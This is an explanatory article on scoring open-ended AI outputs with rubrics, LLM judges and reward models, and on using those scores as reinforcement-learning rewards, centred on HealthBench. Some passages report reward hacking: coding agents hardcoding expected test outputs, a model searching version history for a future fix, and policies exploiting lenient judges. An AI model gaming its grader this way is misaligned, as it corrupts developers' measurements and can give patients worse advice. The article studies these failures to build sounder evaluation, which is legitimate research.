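# Using non-verifiable evaluation scores as rewards or progress signals in reinforcement learning

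## Scores that no program can check, and three uses for them

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the score by comparing an answer with a key or running tests. Nobody can write a comparable program for medical advice or an essay, so people or other models have to judge the responses, and the scores they give are called non-verifiable. Developers use these scores both to reward models during training and to check whether the training is working.

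### How the training works

The policy is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the language-model setting as a simplified version of classical reinforcement learning. A classical agent starts from random behaviour and takes many actions, each of which changes its surroundings. A language model starts out capable, receives a prompt, writes a response and usually gets a single reward for the whole response. A rollout is one such response, or one whole attempt at a longer task.

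Suppose the prompt is a parent's question about a toddler's fever. The training procedure samples several responses from the policy, and a grader scores each one, giving 0.7 to a response that lists the warning signs and 0.4 to one that only recommends rest. The update then shifts the policy's weights slightly so that the first response becomes more probable and the second less. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares responses within such a group. The next batch of responses comes from the changed policy. A run repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps, and at intervals the developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint.

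In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises the expected reward,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where x is a prompt from the training set D, y is a response and r is the reward. Most recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Good medicine appears nowhere in the expression except through r. If r gives points for something that does not help the parent, the optimiser has no way to tell.

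### What a program can and cannot check

For a maths problem with a known answer, r can be a few lines of code that return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, r can return 1 when the code passes its unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its results against the expected ones. Both are verifiable rewards. The fever question has no answer key, and two careful doctors might disagree about whether the reply should have opened with the warning signs. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that open-ended tasks rarely have a unique correct answer, and that the quality of an explanation or a piece of creative writing depends on several things at once, including factuality, completeness and style.

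HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, scores replies that no program can check. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that 262 physicians worked on it. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria for things a response should do or avoid. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the points add up to a score. This scoring is cheap and fairly repeatable, and it can rank two models. But the score depends both on the physicians' judgement about what to ask for and on the LLM's judgement about whether a response meets each criterion.

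So a task can be measurable without being verifiable. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* conflates the two. It starts from the remark that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized" and ends with a law that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The remark holds for a health rubric, since anyone with enough computing power can raise a HealthBench score, but the advice may not improve with the score.

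Wei's criteria make verifiability a matter of degree. They are how far people agree on what a good solution is, how quickly and how many at a time solutions can be checked, how closely the check follows real quality, and how finely it ranks solutions. A competition problem with an answer key does well on most of these. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay, and testing a new diet on a general population would take years. Writing an answer key or a set of test cases beforehand makes a task more verifiable, and a physician's rubric seems to do the same, though less completely. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy proposes a looser test, under which a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automated reward for each. Health questions with an LLM judge pass that test but fall short on Wei's criteria of agreement and of how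 closely the check follows quality.

Many tasks are only partly checkable, because a program can find evidence that an answer is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks of this kind. The public unit tests for a programming problem are an example, since a solution that passes may still have faults they don't cover. A few such checks are possible for health answers too. For example, a program could catch a dose above the permitted maximum, but it could not certify the rest of the advice.

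Tasks at the lower end of the scale also differ from one another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into fully verifiable, ideally verifiable and unverifiable ones, and counts subjective disagreement as a source of noise only for the third group. The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with "splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens". A reader commenting on the post singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify and expects AI to automate them much sooner than the others. Judging the diet belongs in this group, unlike judging which of two good essays is better, because a long enough trial would settle the question.

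Program-checked rewards can also go wrong. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about runs with such rewards, Verma (2026) reports one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In *Lecture 12* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists tricks that coding agents have used to pass tests, such as writing the expected outputs directly into the code. One open model searched the project's version history for the future fix in 24% of its attempts at a software benchmark. Still, the gap between passing and being right is narrower with a program than with a score no program can check, and someone can usually find it by reading the code.

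Developers used learned rewards before verifiable ones. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which Lambert considers the foundation of the modern recipe, used reinforcement learning from human feedback. A network called a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of responses, on about 33,000 prompts, and then supplied the reward while the policy trained on 31,000 more. Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024, added a short stage of verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts, and DeepSeek R1 made that stage the centre of its training in 2025. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that models find a fixed rule harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so developers can train for longer, but only where such a rule exists. Developers adopted rubrics and LLM judges for the remaining tasks. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used written principles in this way in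 2022, and in 2025 Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with rubrics on about 20,000 medical prompts. Developers still use the older rewards alongside the newer ones. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists all three kinds as current methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, calls verifiable rewards a complement to human feedback. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards beat either alone.

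### One health score, three uses

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people optimise it. The popular wording, which Lambert traces to a 1996 essay by Hoskin, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Among ordinary answers to health questions, those with higher HealthBench scores usually give better advice, because knowledge and care improve both the score and the advice. Some answers, however, score high but give poor advice. A casual look at the scores will seldom find these answers, but a long search for high scores probably will. The three common uses of a score differ in how much searching they involve.

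The mildest use is to track the score while training the model on a different reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions. The reward used rubrics from a collection other than HealthBench. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in one run, and a much more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied it in another. Every 50 steps, the team scored a checkpoint on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, but did not use these scores in the reward.

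| Training step | HealthBench score, weak training judge | HealthBench score, strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (a quarter according to the paper's text, but 19% according to its figures). The training score, which came from the weak judge itself, peaked at or next to the last checkpoint, so it never gave a reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and a fall of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale could be partly due to chance. Still, the HealthBench readings are informative because they did not affect training.

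Even then, training can inflate the score. Like the training rubrics, HealthBench gives most of its weight to things a response should contain, so a policy that learns to add content to satisfy the rubrics will tend to score higher on HealthBench too. The HealthBench score rose from 0.212 for the starting model to 0.308 for the final checkpoint, but when the team asked judges to rate answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, they rated the final checkpoint slightly lower overall, at 4.41 out of 7 against 4.64.

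Scores can also be used for selection. A developer who wanted to release the weak-judge model could choose step 200, which has the highest score in the middle column. Even with only ten candidates, the highest score tends to overstate the chosen checkpoint's quality. If all ten were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would be about 1.5 points too high on average. Lambert reports errors of between 0.25 and 1.5 points for most of a set of widely used benchmarks. Step 250 scored within 0.2 points of step 200, so noise of that size could easily have reversed their order.

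The usual protection is to choose a checkpoint on one set of data and report results on another. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains models to work through long documents, fixes its selection rule in advance. It tests on a validation set every two steps and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, or the earlier one in a tie. Testing every candidate takes computing time, and developers commonly use the last checkpoint instead, according to *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). But separate data does not help if the selection score measures the wrong thing. In *RecurSE* (2026), where the model being trained was a rubric judge, selecting by one validation signal alone picked a late, over-optimised checkpoint that scored 5.41 points below the best choice in hindsight.

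Selection also happens across training runs. Developers choose data mixtures and training settings by benchmark scores, and Lambert describes evaluations inside the large laboratories as "more of a training target than a monitoring lens", with teams working to raise 50 or more of them. A laboratory that compares hundreds of recipes by their HealthBench scores is selecting for high HealthBench scores, even if it never uses them in a training update. Reading a score becomes selection as soon as someone changes the recipe because of it, and outsiders cannot see how often that has happened.

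Using the score as the reward r puts the most pressure on it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with HealthBench, using 4,000 of its conversations for training and the other 1,000 for evaluation, with a language model, Qwen3-32B, as the main grader. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's verdicts guided the policy through five passes over 12,519 prompts, or more than 62,000 prompt visits, each with several responses to compare. The team checked the HealthBench score only ten times per run. With so many more verdicts, the policy can learn to exploit any regular mistake the grader makes. If the judge gives credit for a warning sign that the answer only implies, implying it earns the same reward as stating it, and the parent with the feverish toddler may miss it.

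Testing on held-out conversations does not solve this problem. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure, from over-optimisation, where the model really does improve on the measure but the measure no longer tracks the goal. Held-out conversations reveal overfitting, but they can miss over-optimisation if the same grader scores them. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) divides HealthBench into 2,000 conversations for training, 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing, and uses GPT-4.1 both to reward its GRPO run and to evaluate the result. The stated reason is fairness, since a different judge might put the GRPO run at a disadvantage against the paper's own method. That is sensible for comparing methods, but a higher score on the test conversations could mean either that the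 advice had improved or that the policy had learned which faults GPT-4.1 overlooks.

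## Writing a score for open-ended work

A developer can score each reply to the parent of the feverish toddler in several ways. The easier methods mostly leave it unclear what the score means, and making that clear takes a lot of someone's time.

### Marks, comparisons and checklists

The most direct way to score open-ended work is to ask an expert. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, had people from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled work by models and humans and explain their rankings. An expert can notice a fault that nobody thought to list beforehand. But each comparison took over an hour on average, and even then two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training runs involved more than 62,000 prompt visits. At an hour per visit, an expert would need more than 30 years of full-time work to judge one run. So experts mostly mark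 test sets, or write standards for a faster grader to apply.

A pairwise preference is a simpler judgement because the grader only has to choose the better of two responses, and nobody has to agree on what a 7 means. But it doesn't show how much better that response is, in what way, or whether either response is good. It can also produce a winner when the responses hardly differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair, and when the judges scored the responses separately, the average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of ten. Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs, so verdicts on ordinary pairs are probably more consistent. Preferences also seem easier to manipulate than scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues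 (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that LLM judges favour but that do not improve a response. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of absolute scores.

Most of the expense of a learned reward model lies in collecting many such choices. Once trained, the network scores a response in one pass, which takes far less compute than having a large LLM judge reason about it. But Wolfe points out that the standards exist only as an aggregate over thousands of choices, so nobody can inspect or edit them, and changing the safety rules means collecting new preferences. The network may also learn that people tend to choose long or neatly formatted answers.

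*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that last weakness on 1,147 pairs of responses. Three open reward models picked the better response between 47% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. The team deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. We can therefore infer little about how reward models perform on everyday pairs, but training a policy against a reward model will push it toward these difficult cases.

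An LLM judge can give a mark from 1 to 10 with only a prompt and no human data. The mark reflects the judge's own standard of quality. Marks also tend to cluster. In Yagubyan's experiment, both sets of responses averaged above 9, which leaves little room to separate a good answer from a very good one.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps because the judge no longer has to know the subject, such as the medicine behind a health question. But a person or a stronger model must write a good answer for every prompt, and the judge may mark down a reply that takes a different but equally sound approach because it doesn't resemble the reference.

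A rubric scores a response against a list of criteria instead of by overall impression. The term comes from educational assessment, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions such as accuracy and style, from atomic ones, which consist of yes-or-no statements. Most rubrics for reinforcement learning are atomic and specific to one prompt. They show exactly where a response gained or lost points, but they miss anything their author did not list. They also require more grading. With 11 criteria, 16 sampled responses and a separate judge call for each verdict, one prompt takes 176 calls, compared with 16 when each response gets a single overall score.

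Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025) compared several of these signals in one set-up. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Single 1-to-10 mark | 23.9% |
| 1-to-10 mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
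| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer accounts for most of the improvement over the single mark, and the better rubrics add another three or four points. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one mark from 1 to 10, so the rubrics served as better instructions for an overall judgement. HealthBench favours rubric-trained policies because it also grades answers against rubrics. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also both rewarded the policies and graded them. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, is a fairer check. The rubric-trained policy beat the one trained on single marks by up to 7% in relative terms on that test, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Some of the advantage is therefore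 real, but it is probably much smaller than the HealthBench results suggest.

The rubrics have to be specific. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that query-specific human rubrics were better for telling good responses from bad ones.

### How physicians built HealthBench

HealthBench is a good example of an expert rubric. Its physicians came from 60 countries, and the median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark that includes a comparison with HealthBench. UK government testers maintain a public version. According to its documentation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The largest are global health, which tests whether a model adapts to local resources, and responding under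 uncertainty, each with a little over a fifth of the conversations. Emergency referrals make up about a tenth. Each criterion is labeled with the quality it tests: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), awareness of context (16%), communication (8%) or instruction following (4%).

Physicians wrote most of the criteria each for a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of the rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. Those rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, of which 35,028 were specific to one conversation. Criteria naming content to show outnumbered those naming content to avoid by more than two to one. Each rubric had between two and 48 criteria.

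The documentation illustrates the format with the example of a woman who has type 2 diabetes, is about to start insulin and fears needles. A reply earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her blood sugar safely, 6 for addressing her fear, 5 for saying why doctors prescribe insulin and 4 for referring her to her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. HealthBench adds up the points, including penalties, and divides by the total positive points available, here 22. A reply that met every positive criterion but invented a clinical fact would score 14/22, or 0.64, which is more than many honest but incomplete replies would score.

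Physicians writing without AI help scored 0.13 on HealthBench, while GPT-4o scored 0.32. This gap is a reason for caution about the score, because much of it probably comes from length and thoroughness. Busy doctors write briefly, and HealthBench mostly rewards added content. The doctors may well also have left out things that patients need.

Liu and Liu (2025) note in *Dissecting HealthBench* that most of the benchmark's conversations are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and changes of subject of real patients, and that 85% are in English. *GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians set the weights by hand, without stating why one point ranks above another or formally linking the weights to the strength of the medical evidence. It derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes the weights easier to defend, but only for questions that the guidelines cover. *HealthBench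 Professional*, a successor to HealthBench, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, and several physicians settle each rubric together.

### From verdicts to a number

Suppose a rubric has criteria with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, positive for things a response should do and negative for things it should avoid. For each criterion the judge returns g = 1 if it holds for the response and g = 0 if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues write the reward as

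$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The numerator adds the weights of the positive criteria the response meets and the absolute weights of the negative criteria it avoids. The denominator is the sum of all the absolute weights, so R lies between 0 and 1.

Take two answers to the parent with the feverish toddler.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
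|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that call for urgent care | +5 | yes | yes |
| Explains how to keep the child hydrated | +3 | yes | yes |
| Explains how to take the child's temperature | +2 | no | yes |
| States a wrong dose of fever medicine | −4 | no | yes |

Answer A earns 5 + 3 for content and 4 for avoiding the error, which gives 12/14 = 0.86. Answer B earns 5 + 3 + 2 for content and nothing for the last line, which gives 10/14 = 0.71. Without the negative criterion, A would score 8/10 = 0.8 and B would score 10/10 = 1.0, so training on the shorter rubric would push the policy towards the answer with the wrong dose.

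HealthBench's own rule gives A 8/10 = 0.8 and B (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. The two rules always rank answers to the same prompt in the same order. If P is the total of the positive weights, N the total of the absolute negative weights and H the HealthBench score, then

$$R = \frac{P\,H + N}{P + N},$$

which rises whenever H rises. The levels differ, though. A blank reply states no wrong dose, so it scores 4/14 = 0.29 under the first rule and 0 under HealthBench's. Average scores from papers that use different rules are therefore not comparable. Some recipes, including the standard one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), divide by the positive weights and raise any negative result to zero. A response with one serious error and a response with three may then tie, and training gets no reason to prefer the first.

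The ranking in the example flips because the penalty of 4 is larger than the 2 points that B gains from its extra content. With a penalty of 1, B would win again, by 10/11 to 9/11. The weights determine how much merit offsets a given fault, and under any weighted sum a response can make up for a serious fault with enough easy merits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes policies that learn to do this.

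One remedy is to make the penalty very large. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which grades summaries of clinical research, a response loses 6 points for one invented citation, more than the 5 it earns for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, goes further and cancels all positive credit once the judge confirms an error from the rubric's list of pitfalls. ClinConsensus gives no credit to a response that meets too few of its 30 criteria. A veto like the one in *V-Rubrics* would give Answer B a zero, as most doctors would want, but if the judge wrongly sees an error, a good answer loses all its credit too.

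This drawback may explain why penalties have done little for training so far. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with and without negative criteria. It scored 66.2 on HealthBench without them and 63.2 with them, and the team attributes the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference, with 37.2% either way, and suspect that models are bad at guessing which errors a policy will make. Neither result shows that penalties are unnecessary, because both teams measured success with HealthBench, where additional content can offset an error. A policy could have made more dangerous mistakes and still scored the same.

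A penalty can become a reward if a rubric item's wording doesn't match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues say that they phrase pitfalls as things to avoid, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give them a positive weight. But in one of their sample rubrics, they word a pitfall as the fault itself, failing to mention the risks of overcorrecting a patient's blood acidity, and give it a weight of −1. A program that gave every pitfall a positive weight would reward that omission.

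### Who writes the criteria

Expert rubrics are slow to produce, partly because good procedures involve several people. For RubricBench, two annotators each wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer then merged the lists and kept only the checks both supported. Because the annotators saw no responses, they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they liked, but the rubric also has no criterion for errors nobody foresaw. Requiring consensus removes points on which competent people disagree. EvidenceAgentBench, a clinical benchmark, plans a similar review by physicians, but its current rubrics are still its author's drafts.

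The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark with 9,430 criteria for long research reports. Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria, or about two and a half minutes per criterion, even though software had extracted the first drafts. At the same pace, reviewing 11 criteria for each of 110,000 prompts would take over 50,000 hours.

RubricHub has about 110,000 prompts with model-written rubrics. The prompts cover medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat, and the medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria each. Li and colleagues generate each rubric in three stages. First, a model drafts criteria from the question, a sample response and a list of principles, because criteria drafted from the question alone tend to be too general. Next, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write competing drafts,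 and a model is prompted to merge them and remove duplicates. Finally, a model studies two of the best responses and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how the code handles a rare input. These harder criteria keep strong policies from quickly reaching full marks.

Policies trained on rubrics from a single model's plain draft scored 60.9 on HealthBench, and the three stages, added one after another, raised this to 63.8, 65.0 and 66.2. When the team kept the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues but rewrote the rubrics, the score rose from 47.7 to 62.1, so the result depends heavily on the rubrics. With an additional stage of imitation learning on high-scoring answers, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. This does not show that the models are equally capable, since on GPQA-Diamond,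 which is graded against an answer key, the version trained on science rubrics scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7.

The main risk of model-written criteria is that they encode what strong models already do. The third stage of RubricHub takes its criteria from model answers, so a habit those answers share, such as covering every side issue, can become a requirement. RubricHub also supplied the medical rubrics, which had only positive weights, for the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which judges without a rubric rated the trained policy slightly below the starting model.

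Models also overlook what a request leaves unsaid. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly visitors needs places to rest, although neither request says so. Zhang and colleagues found a 27% gap in accuracy between judges using human rubrics and judges using rubrics they had written themselves, and generating more model-written criteria did little to close it. In the table from Gunjal and colleagues, model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians', probably because the models had a reference answer to work from. Without one, their rubrics fell behind by almost three points. A model can turn a good answer into a checklist more easily than it can work out from the question what a good answer needs. Source documents can take the place of a reference answer. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima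 and colleagues derived their criteria from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and the judge used supporting material that the policy never saw.

A third approach is to learn the rubrics from preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, a system of two 8-billion-parameter models. The rubric writer reads a prompt and writes a rubric, and the judge reads the rubric and two responses and picks the better one. Each pair in the training data has a label showing which response was preferred. After a warm-up on synthetic examples, the team alternates between training the judge and training the writer, starting with the judge and keeping the other model fixed each time. The writer earns a reward of 1 when the judge's pick matches the label and 0 otherwise. The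 judge gets the same reward, plus a bonus for going through every criterion in the required format. Training the writer first lowered the average result by 2.4 points, apparently because an untrained judge gives the writer too noisy a signal.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent, and one of the two responses discusses real wars at length. One of the other judges tested preferred this irrelevant response, and another reached no decision. The first criterion from Rubric-ARM's trained writer was that the response must say whether a thumb war is violence, which was enough to identify the better response. Across a set of preference benchmarks, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8, against 70.1 for an earlier system whose writer and judge had learned only by imitation. On preferences about creative and other writing, a kind of data it had not trained on, it scored 63.2,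 where guessing would score about 50.

Rubric-ARM does not need experts to write rubrics, but nothing in its training checks whether a criterion is correct or important. If the people or models that labelled the data tended to choose longer answers, a criterion asking for "thorough detail" would help the judge match their choices and would earn reward. Useless rubrics also often earn reward, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. The resulting rubric is easier to read than a reward model, and a developer can spot a bad criterion and delete it. But it inherits its standards from the same preference data, including any bias toward length or polish. For the toddler's fever, it would penalise a wrong dose only if the people choosing between answers had noticed the error.

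## Testing the grader before it is used

A rubric helps only if the grader applies it correctly, and a developer can check that before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues did this to choose the weak and strong judges for their experiments. They sampled responses from the untrained policy to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, had each candidate judge mark every criterion, and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three leading models from different companies. Using the policy's own responses was sensible because a judge that accurately grades polished answers from a large model may make more mistakes on the vaguer writing of a small one.

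The vote among models was a substitute for experts, who cost more. When experts are used, at least two mark the same sample independently, and the developer counts how often the grader's verdicts match theirs. A false positive is a criterion that the grader credits and the experts reject, and a false negative is the reverse.

Only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria recur often enough for the developer to measure the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates on each one. For the rest, the developer has to pool similar criteria, such as all those that penalise an error. Even then, measuring a false-positive rate of about 10% to within four percentage points takes about 200 criteria that experts have marked as unmet.

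### Agreement and undeserved credits

Mahmoud and colleagues' candidates differed widely. All the figures below are percentages of all criteria.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | False positives, medicine | False negatives, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
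| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

A judge's size is a poor guide to how well it grades, since GPT-OSS-20B did far better than the larger Qwen model. A result in one subject also doesn't carry over to another, since GPT-4o-mini gave almost twice as many false credits in science as in medicine.

A grader can have high agreement even when many of the credits it gives are wrong. Suppose the policy meets 20% of the criteria, and the grader credits 95% of those but also 10% of the rest. It gives deserved credit on 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of all criteria and undeserved credit on 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, so about 30% of its credits are undeserved before training starts. Yet the grader is right on 91% of criteria, close to the best judges in the table, and a grader that rejected everything would be right on 80%.

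In general, if the policy meets a share p of the criteria, and the grader credits a share s of the met ones and a share f of the unmet ones, then

$$\text{undeserved share of credits} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}.$$

With p at 60% instead of 20%, the share of the same grader's credits that are undeserved falls to about 7%. The problem is worst for weak policies and hard rubrics, so the difficult criteria that RubricHub adds in its third stage also make a larger share of the credits suspect.

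Experts also disagree with one another, so a grader can't be expected to match them perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the members of their model panel with human graders and found macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, which they place within the range of agreement between humans reported for HealthBench. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't do well just by rejecting everything. The grader in the example would score about 87, so a grader can match experts as well as they match one another even when three in ten of the credits it gives are undeserved.

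Human-level agreement is also less reassuring in an LLM judge than in a person, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes on every response in the run. Different doctors make different mistakes, so a phrase that misleads one will often not mislead the next.

### What optimisation does to each kind of error

Suppose the judge of the fever answers gives equal credit to a response that lists the warning signs and one that says only to watch for anything worrying. The vague response is easier to write and fits almost any question about a sick child, so it may well spread faster. The developer measured the average false-positive rate over the untrained policy's responses, but training moves the policy towards responses that the judge credits too generously.

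False negatives usually do less damage. If the judge misses a warning sign because of unusual wording, the policy will drift towards wording that the judge recognises, and the parent still gets the warning. The exception is advice that earns no credit in any wording, because the policy then gets no reward for keeping it.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits from their four main runs by cause. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response left unstated, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a response that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. That makes the errors fairly easy to test for in advance. A developer can take answers that meet a two-part criterion,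 delete one of the required parts from each, and check whether the judge still gives credit.

An even simpler test is to submit an answer that contains no solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that LLM judges often rewarded minimal strings of this kind on reasoning problems.

Error rates on a fixed sample don't fully predict how well a grader will work in training. Researchers at Meta and Yale have found that graders with similar agreement led to very different training results. A developer can get somewhat closer to training conditions by sampling 16 responses to each prompt and having experts check only the highest-scoring one. If the policy can already produce responses that exploit a weakness in the grader, undeserved credit should be more common among these top-scoring responses than in the sample as a whole.

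### Biases and stress tests

Some grading errors can occur with any criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity, flattery and claims within a response about its own quality among the features LLM judges are known to favour. The usual test is to change one feature of a response, keep the content fixed, and see whether the score changes.

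*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining learned reward models, automatically tests how several features of a response affect its score. For length, it compares a response with a version three to four times as long. For tone, it compares hedged wording with authoritative wording, and for style, it compares plain prose with text that uses headings and bullet points. It subtracts the neutral version's score from the altered version's and averages the differences across pairs. The documentation recommends using at least 30 pairs per feature and reporting bootstrap intervals, which show how much the average would vary with a different draw of pairs.

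Length is the hardest feature to isolate because lengthening an answer also changes its content. The score should stay level or fall if the added text is padding, but a higher score may be right if the text contains a useful explanation. The same problem arises in training, where a policy that writes more will usually add both useful content and padding.

To test for position bias, the developer shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, found that swapping the order moved models' stated preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A shift of that size would turn a 60% preference for one proposal into a 65% preference for the other. Averaging over both orders removes this bias but doubles the number of calls to the judge. It doesn't fully fix a bad judge, since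 the models with larger shifts were less accurate even after averaging. A judge that scores one response at a time avoids this bias, although the order of the criteria or of the possible marks may still affect its scores.

LLM judges may also prefer their own writing, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024. A judge's high score for its own text isn't enough to show bias, because the text may be better. To test for bias, the developer needs pairs of responses from two models, with verdicts on each pair from both models and from people. If people choose the first model's responses 50% of the time, the second model chooses them 48% of the time and the first model chooses them 60% of the time, then the first model is probably favouring its own responses by about ten percentage points. This bias matters most when the judge and the policy come from the same model family. It is one reason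 to draw a reference panel from several companies.

Other stress tests change text in ways that few readers would notice, or damage it in ways that a judge ought to notice. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds to four judges. On a set of student essays and a benchmark of harmful content, the judges did worst, on average, when only blank lines, spaces or indentation had changed. On paraphrased essays, scored from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score only 40% of the time. Its scores on the essay benchmark were off by only 0.34 points on average, so most of its errors were probably a single point. Errors of that size would hardly change an average over many essays, but GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and a one-point error can reverse their order.

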